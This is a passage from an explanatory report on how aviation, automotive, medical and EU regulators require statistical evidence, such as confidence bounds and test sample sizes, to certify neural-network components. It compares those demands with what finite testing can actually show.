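where n is the number of training images and d, the *VC dimension*, measures how flexible the type of network is. With d at one million and 100 million images, the gap could still be as large as 23 percentage points. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and the MLEAP trials later confirmed this for deep ones. Until better bounds exist, it suggests bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the network's complexity. They need a large test set in addition to the training data, so the applicant is back with a held-out test and its sample sizes.

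Under other objectives, the applicant measures the final network's performance on the test set and passes the result to the safety assessment, then does the same for the version that will run on the aircraft. EASA warns that if developers go back and change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new one.

For safety-related uses, the test set must also be independent of the training set, which EASA explains as having no data point in common. A confidence interval requires the test images to be independent of one another, which this explanation does not guarantee. For example, three hundred images of one pedestrian would satisfy it if none of them appeared in the training set. But EASA says more critical applications should face stricter independence requirements, so an assessor could ask for separate recordings.

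EASA wants the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain, such as fog with dusk or rain with a wet runway. Ten parameters with three values each form 405 pairs of values, and fewer than twenty well-chosen test images could include them all. Testing these pairs is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't establish a low error rate. Even if twenty images were a random sample and produced no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate would be about 14 percent.

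*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone can't satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify that a network is correct across a large input space. This argument holds for the stability and robustness objectives, which cover the whole domain, including edge cases. It is weaker against testing for an error limit, which allows the network to be wrong on some inputs. EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they have so far worked only around individual inputs.

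The guidance is slowly turning into rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) to bring the EU AI Act's requirements into aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not published its responses by September, and that a second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, with comments open until August. This issue adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation, where a person may not be present.

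For a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) listed questions that authorities could ask applicants. The questions include how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. An authority could insist on an upper bound on the error, but the list does not require one. EASA asks for "an appropriate level of performance" and leaves the number to be set case by case.

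### A standard for networks that stops at level C

The aviation industry's own AI standard is still a draft. European and American engineers have worked on it since 2019, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE (2026), the European standards body, calls it the first international standard of industrial best practice for aeronautical products that use AI. A first ballot in spring 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

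SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the committee's draft. The first issue covers only networks that developers train on labelled data before release and then leave unchanged. It also stops at level C, so it excludes software whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will also initially refuse machine learning at those levels.

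The presentation contains two ideas about performance that are hard to reconcile. The first is that a deployed network is software, so it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The second is that safety in machine learning is synonymous with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The second idea fits a vision network much better, because no such network is correct on every image. If a threshold decides whether the network passes, the committee also has to specify how certain the applicant must be that the network meets it. The presentation gives no confidence level or sample size.

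According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a related worry that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the network that will fly. In meetings with industry, the FAA described characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and then supply evidence. Two of them are the "expected error", a statistical measure of the error in use, and the "level of confidence", a quantitative assessment of the quality of the network's output. The second could mean either a confidence interval or the network's confidence score for a single input.

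The FAA has so far proceeded case by case. Its first example was a small network by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function and submitted a description of the network's operating conditions, its training data, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance, but gave the network no relief from the requirements for being only one part of a larger program. Similarly, under EASA's approach, a developer may be able to justify a looser error limit because a pilot or a second sensor catches mistakes, but this doesn't by itself reduce the rigour required at the network's level.

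By stopping at level C, the authorities avoid the failure-rate limits that nobody can test. The FAA's usual limit for a major failure condition is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing that a function meets it takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would collect in a year. For a minor condition at 10⁻³, 3,000 hours are enough. None of the objectives above requires a direct statistical test, but one is feasible at the levels where the authorities are prepared to accept a network, at least if the aircraft can run the network without relying on it and somebody checks its answers.

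### Targets for cars

ISO 21448 is the standard for hazards that arise without any broken part, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. It uses an *acceptance criterion*, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and a *validation target*, which is a value the developer uses to argue that the criterion is met. A common criterion is that the car should be at least as safe as human drivers.

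Suppose a developer will accept one injury from needless braking in 10⁸ hours, and one needless braking in 100 injures somebody. The validation target could then be at most one needless braking in a million hours, which the developer can show with three million hours of driving in which none occurs. Testing the injury rate directly would take a hundred times as many hours. The target depends on the figure of one in 100, for which the developer needs separate evidence.

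ISO 21448 includes a worked example of a statistical argument, but Patel and Jung note that it assumes a single environment and does not establish what holds in another. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, covers networks that meet their safety requirements in only part of their input space. Developers must identify that part and report it to the team building the larger system. This is useful if the team acts on it, for example by making the car slow down in fog. Identifying where the requirements hold still takes enough independent recordings in each condition, and KITTI and nuScenes had too few even at a limit of 1 percent.

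### What driverless miles can settle

The RAND figure that Zhao and colleagues started from, 275 million miles without a death, comes from *Driving to Safety*, which Kalra and Paddock published in 2016. They applied the zero-failure bound to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of

T = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive enough miles to test the death rate. More common outcomes require much less driving. Kalra and Paddock used rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, which give required distances of 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Showing that the death rate is 20 percent lower takes about 11 billion miles if the developer wants an 80 percent chance of success, because the fleet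 will have deaths and the test must distinguish two similar rates.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, has now driven far enough to settle some of these questions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where they operate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 87 to 99 percent. Its rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury was 85 percent lower, with a wider interval of 39 to 99 percent. Waymo's own researchers conducted the study, and the human figures depend on estimates because police records miss many minor crashes. Even so, an error in the human benchmark would have to be very large to explain the intersection result.

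Deaths were too rare for a reliable comparison at 56.7 million miles. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and a fleet three times as deadly would still have a 16 percent chance of none. Waymo had reported 127 million miles by September 2025, over which human drivers would have about 1.4 deaths. Even 275 million miles would be enough to show that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers only if nobody had died. With one death the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million.

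Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also requires deciding which deaths to count. A speeding driver may hit a stationary robotaxi and kill someone without any fault in the robotaxi's software. Excluding such deaths is reasonable only if the death rate for human drivers excludes the same kind of case.

Comparing a fleet with human drivers differs from checking it against a fixed limit because the human rate is itself an estimate, and it changes with the roads, weather and drivers included. The national figure covers rural highways and drunk drivers, so a fleet that stays on city streets could beat it without driving any better than a careful person on the same streets. The human rate is also a fairly loose standard. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 33 times the limit of 10⁻⁸ that Goldman and Tsotsos cite for cars, so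 a fleet could be ten times safer than people and still miss that limit.

Crash rates measure the safety of the whole car, including its laser scanners, radar, planning software and brakes, so they are little help in estimating how often the cameras missed someone whom another sensor found. A city government deciding whether to allow robotaxis can reasonably consider only crashes, but an engineer who wants to remove the laser scanner needs the vision component's error rate, which Waymo's driving record doesn't provide. That record also covers many software versions, not just the latest one.

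### Intervals in medicine

Medical regulators ask for confidence intervals much more plainly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends them in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, for both *sensitivity* (the share of sick patients who test positive) and *specificity* (the share of healthy patients who test negative). Its 2025 draft guidance on devices that contain AI extends this to groups of patients, because an overall figure can hide poor results in one group.

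*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence for the first autonomous AI system that the FDA authorised for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The trial recruited 900 patients with diabetes from ordinary clinics. The system's sensitivity was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2), against a goal of 85 percent set in advance. Its specificity was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7), against a goal of 82.5 percent.

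The interval for specificity lies entirely above its goal, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85 percent, so the trial leaves open whether the true sensitivity meets its goal. The FDA still authorised the system in 2018. That seems defensible for a screening test, because many patients would otherwise have no eye examination, and the interval shows how much doubt remains. The trial also recruited patients in the kind of clinic that would use the system, whereas most tests of automated driving can't match the conditions of use as closely.

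Researchers who develop such systems report intervals far less often. *Confidence Intervals Uncovered* (Christodoulou et al., 2024) examined all 221 papers on image segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour) from the 2023 edition of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging. More than half gave no measure of how much performance varied, and only one reported a confidence interval.

Christodoulou and colleagues then reconstructed the missing confidence intervals by estimating the spread of the results from the published averages. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well two outlines overlap, the median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median difference between the best method and the runner-up was 0.01. In more than 60 percent of papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the best method's interval.

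Those winners may still have been better, because two methods tested on the same patients tend to fail on the same cases, and a direct comparison can then be more precise than either interval. A second study by Christodoulou and colleagues, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), accounted for this similarity and still estimated that the probability of a false claim of superiority was above 5 percent in 86 percent of classification papers and 53 percent of segmentation papers. A hospital choosing software from the published rankings could therefore be relying on differences due to chance. The developers could have added an interval with a few lines of code and no new data.

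### European law and an audit that requires random samples

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The article on accuracy sets no error rate, confidence level or sample size. For cars and aircraft, the accuracy requirement applies only through each sector's rules, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications.

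An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the audit catalogue of TÜV Austria, a certification company, which fills in requirements that the law leaves out. The company's auditors have used it on several systems already in production. To pass, a developer needs a precise statistical definition of the domain where the system will work, minimum performance requirements based on the risk, and a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from that domain.

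That is almost exactly what a valid upper bound needs, and it goes further than the aviation or road documents. The auditors' experience also shows that developers often fall short before anyone calculates an interval. Schweighofer and colleagues list test information that leaked into training, vaguely defined domains and missing checks for later changes in the data. But the catalogue can't reduce the amount of testing a strict limit requires. A pedestrian detector with a limit of 10⁻⁸ would still need 300 million random encounters without an error.

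### Demands compared with what a test could show

The smallest tests that could show some of these limits, at 95 percent confidence and without a single failure, differ enormously:

| Use | Limit | Smallest test | What authorities accept now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening, missed disease | 20% | 14 patients with the disease | A clinical trial with intervals |
| Aircraft function, minor failure | 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 hours | Process evidence and test results |
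| Aircraft function, major failure | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | Guidance exists, the standard is a draft |
| Driverless car, deaths at the human rate | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | No fixed mileage |
| Aircraft function, catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | No machine learning for now |

The authorities' refusal in the last row is consistent with the statistics. If they later open levels A and B based on process evidence, they will rely on a link between process and failure rate that nobody has measured for networks. The FAA's plan to begin with minor functions and expand as confidence grows could supply some evidence of that link, but good results at 10⁻³ per hour don't show that the same methods can achieve 10⁻⁹.

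Regulators could ask for more evidence than they do for the functions in the middle rows. An applicant with a level C or D function could run the finished network on aircraft in service, record independent flights and report an upper bound on the failure rate per hour. That would address the FAA's complaint about judging the process instead of the product. It would also give the authorities a set of networks for which they know both how the developers worked and how often the result failed, which they currently lack.
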